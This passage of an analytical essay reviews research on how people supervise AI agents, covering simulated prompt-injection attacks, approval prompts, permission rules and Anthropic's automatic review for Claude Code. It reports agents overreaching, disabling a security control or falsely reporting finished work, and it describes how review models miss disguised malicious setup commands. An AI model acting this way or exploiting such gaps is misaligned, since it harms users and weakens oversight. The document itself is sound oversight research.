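| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Taxi comparison | 7.9% | 15% |

The researchers think this depends on how easily people can check the agent's work. An interrupted user can look over a letter or open a citation in a few seconds, but can't easily tell that one taxi fare is $10 too high or find a message the agent has deleted. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in subject and in the kind of attack. The groups were also small. If the 60 people who had alerts were spread evenly, about 20 did each task, so 15% is 3 people and 50% is 10.

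If checking is what matters, an alert should include the evidence, for example by showing an unfamiliar address beside the one the contact normally uses.

The paper also describes an "Awareness-Action Gap", in which people know a task is risky but are no more careful. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, the published questionnaire for the cover-letter task describes the attack before asking participants how severe such a problem is. If the medical questionnaire did the same, participants gave their rating after learning of the attack, and they may not have considered the task risky while doing it.

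### Did technical experts do worse?

With the disclaimer, technical professionals noticed attacks in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for other participants. They also noticed attacks slightly less often with the reminder and the alert. In the task about adding software, none of the professionals noticed the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of other participants. When assessing code, 9.1% of professionals and 13.5% of the others noticed the attack.

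The researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge an agent's output and take for granted how the agent produced it. A programmer might check that a recommended package suits the project without noticing that its name imitates a well-known one.

The differences are too small to establish that professionals were worse at noticing attacks. Everyone did three tasks, so 6.8% and 9.6% correspond to 14 of 207 tasks for professionals and 33 of 342 for others. A gap of that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if both groups were equally good at noticing attacks. The percentages for the coding tasks would fit 0 and 2 out of 22 professionals, and 3 and 5 out of 37 others.

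It is also unclear who did which tasks. The methods section says the researchers gave each person a random set of three tasks, but the appendix says they gave the set containing the medical and coding tasks to people with relevant backgrounds. If professionals did more of those tasks, and the attacks in them were harder to spot, that alone would lower their overall rate.

The difference between education levels was clearer. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.64% of attacks, compared with 10.68% for people with less education. Participants aged 35 or over also noticed fewer attacks than younger ones. Because each characteristic was analysed separately, the results don't show how much of the education gap is due to education and how much to age.

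Another experiment found the opposite pattern for skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent on short Python programming tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The trend was statistically significant, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

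The two results may be compatible. The defects were ordinary programming errors, such as billing code that ignored refunds, and programming knowledge helps people find those. It may help much less with spotting an imitation package or an instruction hidden in a comment. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. In that study, 44 professional developers wrote security-related code with and without an AI assistant, and none produced a fully secure program. The researchers had told them that security would be evaluated, but only a few considered it while using the assistant.

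Older research on automation also found that expertise offers limited protection. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that both novices and experts fail to check automated systems properly when multitasking. Expert users of agents therefore shouldn't assume they are safe, but there is little evidence that their expertise makes them less safe.

### People who had seen AI go wrong before

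The HAT-Lab researchers also compared the 193 people who reported earlier problems with AI systems to the other 110. If the popular view is right, people who have already seen an AI system fail should be more careful.

| Average rating out of 5 | Reported earlier problems | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI to do tasks accurately | 3.65 | 4.30 |
| How often they double-check AI | 4.31 | 3.82 |
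| Confidence that they can spot problems | 3.96 | 4.11 |

People who reported problems trusted AI less than the others and said they checked it more, but they were nearly as confident that they could catch its mistakes. They also noticed more attacks in the experiment, 9.52% compared with 5.04%.

That last comparison uses slightly different groups. About 24 people were unsure whether they had come across problems before. The researchers counted them among the "others" when comparing attitudes, but among those with earlier problems when comparing how many attacks people noticed.

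This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. Sceptical people look more closely at what an AI system produces and find more errors, so they have more bad experiences to report. The same scepticism would help them notice an attack in the experiment. People who use AI heavily may also have seen more failures and know better what normal output looks like.

The question was whether people had ever "heard of or experienced issues with AI systems", with incorrect outputs as one example. Somebody who had read a news story about a chatbot's mistake could answer yes. The result mixes direct and second-hand observation, and most of the problems people had in mind may not have involved an agent misusing its access.

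Another result weakens the argument that bad experiences help by making people check more. Participants who said before the tasks that they often double-checked AI noticed 8.26% of attacks, and those who said they checked less often noticed 8.22%. People may not know how much they check, or they may check for the wrong things. One participant looked only for simple syntax errors because he trusted the AI to get the logic right.

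The paper reports a strong link between noticing attacks and low trust during a task. Participants with little trust in the agent's output noticed 23.19% of attacks, compared with 7.02% for those with more trust. But participants rated their trust after seeing the output, so some presumably trusted it less because they had noticed something wrong.

Smaller differences in this part of the paper deserve little weight because its figures do not always agree. The rates for people with and without earlier problems imply that they noticed attacks in 62 of 651 tasks and 13 of 258, a total of 75, but the rates for the three protections imply a total of 128. The lower total may count only attacks that people described correctly, but this is not stated in the table. The finding that people who noticed an attack had reported more checking beforehand also has two p-values, 0.045 in the text and 0.054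 in the table. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05, so only the value in the text would make the finding significant.

### Warnings that raise trust

People who had the constant reminder or the interrupting alert but missed the attack often said they trusted AI more at the end. One IT professional said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The researchers conclude that users can take a warning as a sign of a well-made system. Some employees in the phishing trials similarly felt protected by the page that told them they had failed.

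But people who missed the attacks also had another reason to trust AI more, since as far as they could tell, the agents had done three useful jobs without trouble. A teacher in the study used to think that people should double- or triple-check AI, but decided that "this was just fine". A task feels like a success when the user doesn't notice the attack, and Barron's experiments with gambles showed that a run of successes makes people bolder. Since every participant had some kind of warning, the study cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of apparently good results.

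The researchers also argue that people appreciate being interrupted, because participants who had the alert rated the experience as the most pleasant. But within that group, those who missed the attack despite the alert gave a higher average rating (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed it (3.96).

Research on chatbots offers only limited support for the idea that warnings raise trust. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people about short passages of advice, some with disclaimers. One respondent wrote in a comment that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased confidence in what it said. In the ratings, however, neither the presence nor the position of a disclaimer significantly changed how much influence people said the AI had.

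A more direct test found a small effect in the opposite direction. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real dilemma of their own with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A banner saying only that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect on their opinion of it. Banners that described the flattery reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but the chatbot's advice still influenced people about as much as it did without a warning.

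A warning about one answer can also affect how people see the others. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared while people used a chatbot. The warnings led people to examine individual answers more closely, but overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. Some participants called the warnings reassuring or a safety net, and the researchers point out that an answer without a warning might then seem more trustworthy. For agents, the reassurance from a missing warning could matter more than any reassurance from the warning itself. If alerts catch half of the attacks, a user who relies on them may assume nothing is wrong during the other half.

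### What "over 90%" means

The researchers' main evidence in favor of simulated attacks is that over 90% of people who noticed one said they would be more cautious in future. This figure covers only participants who had the constant reminder or the interrupting alert. Those groups noticed something in 36 and 45 tasks, respectively, so the figure describes at most 81 of the 303 participants.

All of them had both received a warning and experienced an attack. Their answers cannot show that experience teaches more than warnings, because no group had one without the other. The people who noticed attacks also trusted AI less than other participants before they began, so they may have been more inclined to become more careful whatever happened.

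The final survey asked participants, "Will you be more cautious when using agentic systems in the future?", and they could answer yes, no or unsure. "Yes" was the obvious answer after 40 minutes in an experiment that turned out to be about security. The researchers did not check the permissions on participants' own agents or contact them again later. Of the four outcomes described earlier, the study measured whether participants noticed a risk and said they would be more careful, but not whether they changed a setting or avoided harm.

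The survey question closest to permissions asked what protections people wanted. Of all participants, 54.1% wanted limits on what agents could do without consent in high-risk cases, 51.8% wanted to confirm sensitive actions such as sending email, and 61.1% wanted real-time warnings. Only 31.7% wanted permissions and data separated between apps, although this would help prevent leaks like the one in the flight booking. Participants were saying how they wanted companies to design agents, not choosing their own settings.

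The researchers also say that experience turned people's general worry about privacy into a more specific concern about data leaking from one tool to another. That change would help users decide which permissions to restrict. But according to the published questionnaires, the researchers asked about concerns only at the end, so there are no earlier answers for comparison.

All participants rated the tasks as at least moderately realistic, but the mailbox and medical records belonged to the experiment, so their own data was never at risk. Someone who saw an agent send her tax return to a stranger might react more strongly.

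### Would a practice simulator work?

Research on industrial control includes the comparison that HAT-Lab lacks. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. During training, the researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of ten faults. The researchers gave feedback after each training session so that these students would know what the aid had missed.

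The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it missed a fault, 80% of those who had only been told about failures missed the fault too, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced them. Those who had experienced failures had also checked the system more often while everything seemed fine. The percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the difference was statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence here that people can learn something from experiencing failures that they don't learn from a warning.

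The advantage did not last. When the aid missed a second fault, 22.2% of the students who had only been told about failures overlooked it, about the same as the 18.2% of those who had trained with simulated failures. One real failure had apparently taught the first group what the simulations taught the second. Training is still useful if the first real failure could do serious harm. If an agent has already sent a user's tax return to a criminal, being alert the next time helps her little.

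Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched for missed faults but were no more suspicious of its diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end, 74% of students followed its recommendation, with almost no difference between the two groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch for missed faults. They conclude that training should include failures of each main function. An AI agent has many more functions than this aid had, so practising with a malicious email might not prepare a user for a false price or a fake software package.

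For coding agents, the effect of seeing a failure may fade quickly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people found and fixed a hidden defect 50% of the time (12 of 24) when the agent's code had visibly failed its checks in the task just before, but only 9% of the time (1 of 11) when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

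People in that study also saw their results after the first three tasks, including any hidden defects they had missed. They fixed 27.8% of hidden defects in the first half and 51.4% in the second. The feedback may have made them better at checking, though some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks. It did not teach them to recognize when they had not checked well enough. Their average confidence rating was 4.17 out of 5 in the first half and 4.09 in the second, and 79% of the defects they failed to fix were in work they had rated 4 or 5 for confidence.

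A simulator would also have to teach people what to look for, since being suspicious may not help much on its own. In the game *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned AI agents to find out which one was deceiving them. Although players knew that deception was part of the game, they picked the right agent in only 235 of 415 sessions (56.6%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Players who asked the maximum of eight questions did no better than the rest.

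In HAT-Lab, 84.5% of participants said they would probably recommend the experiment to others as a way to learn about AI safety. But most missed the attacks, and people who miss a simulated attack learn nothing from it until someone shows them what happened. A training version would need to show them immediately, while they can still go back and look at the message or fare that fooled them.

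## Two studies of the permissions people give agents

The HAT-Lab study did not look at the permissions people set, but two other experiments had people decide what an agent could do. The first reports that people grant less access when an agent makes a mistake, which is close to the popular view. In the second, people who wrote rules for an agent before it started work allowed more overreach than people who wrote none.

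### Permission to share data

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific and removed two invalid responses. Participants used a website to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether to share data with a tool, such as giving a tax program a Social Security number to look up last year's return. They could choose to always share the data, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

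The "mistake" was that in 5 of the 20 questions, the assistant requested something the task did not need. Participants read the request and had to spot the unneeded item themselves. They did not see an agent misuse anything, and they suffered no consequences. All 20 questions also included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data, so the experiment did not compare a mistake with a warning.

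When every requested item was necessary, 17.2% of the 203 people never chose "always share". When the request included an unneeded item, this rose to 25.6%, or 17 more people. The share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%, or 22 more people. Wu and colleagues call users "significantly less willing" to grant permissions after a mistake, but they report no significance test for this comparison.

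The first of these changes may have nothing to do with mistakes, because people answered 15 questions without an unneeded item and only 5 with one, so they had fewer chances to choose "always share" in the second set of questions. Someone who picks that answer at random one time in ten has a 21% chance of never picking it in 15 questions and a 59% chance in 5. The increase in permanent refusals is more convincing, because more people chose it despite having fewer chances.

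Even that increase may show only that people refused the unneeded item. A user who won't give a weather app her passport number has judged that request inappropriate, but she may trust the assistant as much as before. Testing whether a mistake makes people warier would require comparing their answers to ordinary requests before and after it. Wu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The researchers asked participants which data they thought the assistant would need, so we can see how people responded when they recognized that an item wasn't needed.

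| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Always share | Share this time | Refuse this time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41.8% | 47.1% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.1% | 36.0% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| No | Yes | 30.2% | 48.2% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| No | No | 16.6% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 41.4% |

People shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they believed the task required it, and 38% of the time when they correctly believed it did not. Recognizing that the data was unneeded probably led people to share less, although people who are protective of their data may also be quicker to call a request unnecessary.

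The subject of the request made a large difference too. People chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of financial ones. Within travel, they gave permanent access in 43.9% of requests involving a calendar and 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant would find passport scans and visa records. People under 25 chose "always share" more often than those over 55 (35.0% compared with 25.5%), and people who knew AI tools well chose it more often than those who did not.

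### Predicting permissions from past choices

Answering so many questions is tiring, so Wu and colleagues built a system to predict the answers. A language model uses a person's past decisions, some demographic details and her stated attitudes to privacy and AI to predict whether she would share a new item. A second program makes its own prediction from the choices of people whose past answers resemble hers, much as a film recommendation service does. When that prediction has high confidence, the language model also receives it.

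The combined model correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 people. About 69% of these decisions were to share, so always predicting sharing would have been right about 69% of the time. Without any record of a person's past choices, the model was slightly less accurate than that, at 66.9%. With the person's answers to one to four earlier questions, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. When restricted to predictions with very high confidence, it was right 94.4% of the time but left about three quarters of the decisions to the user.

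The researchers tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. More than half of all answers applied to a single occasion instead, so the model may do worse on decisions people are less sure about. It also shared 15.2% of the items that people had said never to share.

Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce the user's usual choices, and people often shared data the task did not need. The model's inputs also exclude the agent's mistakes. If an assistant leaked a user's tax return on Monday, the model would still base Tuesday's predictions on the choices she made before the leak. She would have to make some stricter decisions herself before its predictions could reflect her change of mind.

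### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan tested actions as well as data access. The participants were 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised the simulated day of 18 actions described earlier, in which an assistant handled email, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans.

One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. Another group of 44 had automatic review, for which a language model had judged each action before the experiment. It let 8 actions run and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. Because participants in this group still decided every case of overreach themselves, the results do not show what happens when automatic review misses one.

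The remaining 35 people set rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the journey time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Rules set in advance |
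|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time. People felt about equally in control in all three groups, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how much overreach they had stopped.

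The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules led to 199 prompts about overreach, and people approved 133 of them. Another 15 cases of overreach ran automatically under "allow" rules, while "never" rules blocked 31. People had approved 90% of the overreach that went ahead.

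Comparing the 66.8% approval rate with 40.3% somewhat exaggerates the difference, because participants who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, which left the more permissive people to answer them. Counting everyone, 60.4% of overreach went ahead under the rules, still much more than the 40.3% when people were asked about every action.

Users would not object to all of this overreach. When the assistant tried to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of people who were asked to approve every action allowed it, as did all 31 people whose rules triggered a prompt. Many probably found the call helpful. Without it, the approval rates for overreach prompts fall to 32% and 61% in the two groups, so the gap does not depend on that one action.

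### Reading private messages

The last action the assistant attempted that day was reading the user's private messages, one of the seven overreach actions. Participants had already seen it attempt 17 other actions. For those asked to approve every action, this was the eighteenth prompt, and 12 of 34 (35%) allowed the assistant to read the messages. For those with automatic review, it was the tenth prompt, and 19 of 44 (43%) allowed it.

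In the rules group, the outcome depended first on each person's rule for private information. Ten people had chosen "never", so the system blocked the action without asking them. Two had chosen "allow", so the assistant read the messages. The other 23 had chosen "ask" and saw a prompt, which 17 approved and 6 denied. The assistant therefore read the messages of 19 of the 35 people (54%).

With groups this small, chance could explain the difference on any single action. But the rules group approved a larger share of the prompts it saw for all seven overreach actions.

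The experiment does not show why. People may have relaxed because they took a prompt as a sign that their rule was working, much as some HAT-Lab participants felt safer after an alert. Their preferences may also have been weak. Before the day began, everyone answered questions about similar actions, including whether the assistant should read private messages they had not asked it to touch. In 56 cases, people in the rules group had said "never" to the matching question but then set the rule to "ask". They approved 24 of those actions when prompted.

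### Writing rules before seeing the agent work

"Ask" was a sensible choice for someone who had never seen the assistant at work. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach, including an attempt to read bank transactions, without blocking any useful work, but participants could not have known that when they set the rule. A "never" rule for spending would also have blocked the airport taxi they needed. The results suggest that if a company asks new users to set broad rules during onboarding, many will put off the decision until a prompt appears, and may then approve what the agent proposes.

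The study did not test how watching the assistant for a day would change the rules people write. At the end, participants saw a list of the actions that had run and said whether they were happy with each one, but they could not revise their rules and supervise another day. Experience might have led them to write narrower rules, such as letting the assistant message people they already knew but forbidding it to open their bank account. It might also have made their rules looser, since nothing bad happened when people approved overreach.

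Yan worked alone, and the study has other limits. The session lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, so participants lost nothing by approving overreach. The three designs also differed in several ways, including which actions produced prompts, so we cannot tell whether writing the rules caused the result.

Another concern is that Yan assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was too small. Only 16 of the 35 people in that group came from the random assignment. Among people recruited before this extra recruitment, the rules group blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, with a confidence interval from 9.8 to 40.2. The later recruits therefore do not explain the main result, although 16 people is a very small group.

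### Competence and authority

A user who sees an agent make a mistake might trust its work less or take away some of its access, and people seem to treat these as separate decisions. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. Students' trust averaged 3.10 out of 5 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for this task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others.

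Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation as a risk. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for regretting what an agent did without approval, even when it did it well. The quality of the work may have contributed to the regret, since students also rated the email task as less successful than the others. The agent had not clearly overreached, because the task was to send an email. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still wanted a chance to review it. The students wanted the final say over something they could not undo, which is a reason to change a permission even if the agent has made no mistake.

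Software practitioners describe a similar distinction. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 of them for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its maker because of experience or reputation. But 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Salerno and colleagues did not check whether these answers matched the respondents' actual settings.

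*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found that users who had experienced an agent failure proposed changing the agent's permissions less often than users who thought the failure plausible but had never had it happen. Those who had experienced it leaned towards giving clearer instructions or checking the work. The 73 participants, all frequent users of agents, each read descriptions of five failures, such as an agent disabling a security control or falsely reporting that it had finished a job. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious on a five-point scale than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points.

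This study is some of the most direct evidence against the popular view, but it recruited people who still used agents often, so it would have missed anyone who gave up after a disaster. Those who stayed may have had milder failures. They may also have learned from experience that most failures are easy to fix, in which case their calm was justified. They preferred to respond to failures with instructions, but an instruction cannot block an action as a permission setting can.

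Mittal and colleagues also report that people tended to propose permission changes when an agent had exceeded its authority, and closer checking when it had misreported its work. This distinction seems reasonable, since removing an agent's access to the calendar will not stop it from misreporting its work.

### How much one mistake should count

How far a single mistake should lower a user's opinion of an agent depends on what she has already seen. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that her assistant makes a serious mistake in 1 task in 500, and a 10% chance that it makes one in 1 task in 20. If it makes a serious mistake on its first task, the chance that she has the worse assistant rises to

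(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.002) ≈ 74%

If it had already completed 100 tasks without a serious mistake, the same failure would leave that chance at only about 2%.

To decide about access, she also needs to know how long a mistake takes to fix and how much time the assistant saves her. Suppose each serious mistake takes 40 hours to fix, and the assistant saves half an hour per task. After a failure on the first task, she should expect mistakes to take up about an hour and a half per further task, which is more than the assistant saves, so she should restrict its access. A failure that follows 100 good tasks should hardly change her estimate of the assistant's competence. She should then expect to lose only about seven minutes per task to mistakes, less than the assistant saves, so she can reasonably leave its access unchanged.

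This reasoning applies only to access the assistant needs. If the assistant deletes some old tax emails while sending a return to the accountant, its user loses almost nothing by removing its ability to delete, however reliable she thinks it is. The mistake may prompt her to check her settings, but she already had good reason to change them.

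## Claude Code and the move from approval prompts to automatic review

Participants in Yan's experiment answered at most 18 prompts about an invented person's affairs, while programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may answer dozens or hundreds a day about their own work. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans, citing its records of programmers' answers. In late October, it began extending that default to most of its other apps.

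### Why Anthropic stopped relying on prompts

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network. A few safe commands, such as one that prints text on the screen, were exempt, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. The company thought asking for approval could work because most users were programmers, who could read a command and judge what it would do. But approval fatigue appeared within weeks, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

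Anthropic then added a sandbox, which lets the agent edit files in the project folder but by default cuts it off from the network. The agent can do less damage there, so it rarely has to ask for approval, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. However, users have to configure the sandbox for each new tool, and some preferred a setting that turned off all prompts without adding another check.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced automatic review, which it calls "auto mode". Its aims included protecting people who had turned their prompts off and letting the agent work alone for longer. As Anthropic points out in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a user who has to approve every command can't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to interrupt its customers less. It reports that business users with automatic review complete about 25% more code changes.

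Agents still need people after approval prompts are removed. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarizes a study of Anthropic staff in which Claude spent about 80% of each interactive session waiting for somebody to answer. Nearly all of the staff already used automatic review, so Claude was probably waiting mostly for instructions and answers to questions rather than approvals.

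The new default did not apply to users who had already chosen a different setting. They might see a single message asking whether to switch, but they could keep their setting, even if it turned off every prompt. People who aren't programmers now have similar options. Anthropic's guide to its Chrome extension lists three: approve each action, let automatic review approve them, or skip all approvals.

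### How automatic review works

Claude Code allows some actions without review, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder. It sends most others, including commands and web requests, to a second model for review. According to Anthropic, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents a persuasive explanation or instructions hidden in a web page from influencing the decision.

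The second model first makes a quick check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags the action, the model reviews it again more slowly. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account, and automatic review blocked the attempt because the role did not match the request.

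Anthropic tested an early version of automatic review on its employees' work. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed nine of 52 real cases of overreach (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

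### What a 97% approval rate means

By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. These figures alone do not show that people had stopped reading. If 1 prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, a user who read every prompt and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.95%. Real users refused 3%, or 60 in every 2,000, so most refusals probably had other causes, such as disagreement with the agent's approach.

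Anthropic contrasts this with the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before it starts work. Users reject 39% of those plans, which suggests that they will push back when a decision seems worth their time. But the comparison doesn't measure attention very well, because there are usually several reasonable ways to do a job, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes.

Reviewing a plan doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. In a randomized trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work with a coding agent they had told to favour one of two defensible options. The analysts accepted the agent's choice on 86% of analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half then rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

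Users' settings are better evidence that they found prompts tiresome, because users had to act to change them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. About 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. Nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. These rules were often broad enough to cover any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can.

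Some of these people may have been careful. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends turning off all checks only on isolated systems, where an agent has little to damage. The figures do not show how many of the sessions without prompts ran on such systems.

### One dangerous command

To compare people with automatic review directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

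Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and automatic review disagreed, so we can work out the rest of the table.

| | Automatic review blocked the command | Automatic review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a person and automatic review to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than automatic review alone. People might do better if they checked only a few cases that automatic review flagged as doubtful, but this experiment did not test that.

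Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early, but only about 5% of the time when they had already seen at least 50 prompts. This looks like habituation, which also made people less careful in the app-store experiment. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts before the command may have been those who clicked through fastest from the start.

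The testers also had less reason to be careful than people at work, because a command that deletes every file is little threat in an environment built for a study. The early laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. Programmers protecting their own work might well refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The 89% may also overstate how well automatic review works. A clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task is easier to identify than an agent's overreach, which often looks like a reasonable next step. That may be why automatic review missed more of the real cases from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also designed the comparison and published it to support a product decision. Even so, 13.6% and 89% are so far apart that typical users would outperform automatic review only if these problems had distorted the results a great deal.

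### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review.

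These sessions involved real projects, so they avoid the main weakness of the test with paid testers. But automatic review was still optional rather than randomly assigned, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced or had different work to do.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the software may have flagged one kind more readily. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones. The share of all sessions that were flagged and contained serious harm would then be

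manual approval: 1% × 6.3% = 0.063%

automatic review: 3% × 2.4% = 0.072%

In that case, automatic review would look slightly worse. The error could also be in the opposite direction, because sessions with automatic review may last longer and give the agent more chances to do harm. Without the flagging rates, the figures are weak evidence about which arrangement is safer overall.

### Willison's response

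The programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection, agrees with Anthropic that people cannot stay safe if they have to approve actions every few steps, and he thinks automatic review is the better solution. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he worries more about attackers than about accidents.

Anthropic had commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test such attacks. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with automatic review. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average with all checks off, so the review added very little to the protection the models already provided. The attacks had also been tuned to defeat an older Claude model.

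Willison would like more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool steals the user's data, but the command looks like ordinary setup, and he doubts that any version of automatic review could stop it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Automatic review missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization, partly because it does not check edits inside the project folder.

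Willison prefers to limit agents' permissions so that they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. This approach does not depend on a person or a model noticing a harmful command before it runs.

### A game about approving commands

People do much better when they are looking for threats. Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three.

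| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Delete every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Add a job that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Install a package with a misleadingly familiar name | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task | Open the file that holds cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players caught about 88% of the obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers refused fewer than 14% of commands that the company called clearly dangerous. The two rates are only roughly comparable because the commands and the people differed. But players only had to judge commands and knew that some were bad, while the testers were trying to program.

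The number of threats also changes what it is sensible to do. Suppose that 60% of dangerous commands look suspicious, and so do 3% of safe ones. If 34% of all commands are dangerous, the chance that a suspicious one is dangerous is

(0.34 × 0.6) ÷ (0.34 × 0.6 + 0.66 × 0.03) ≈ 91%

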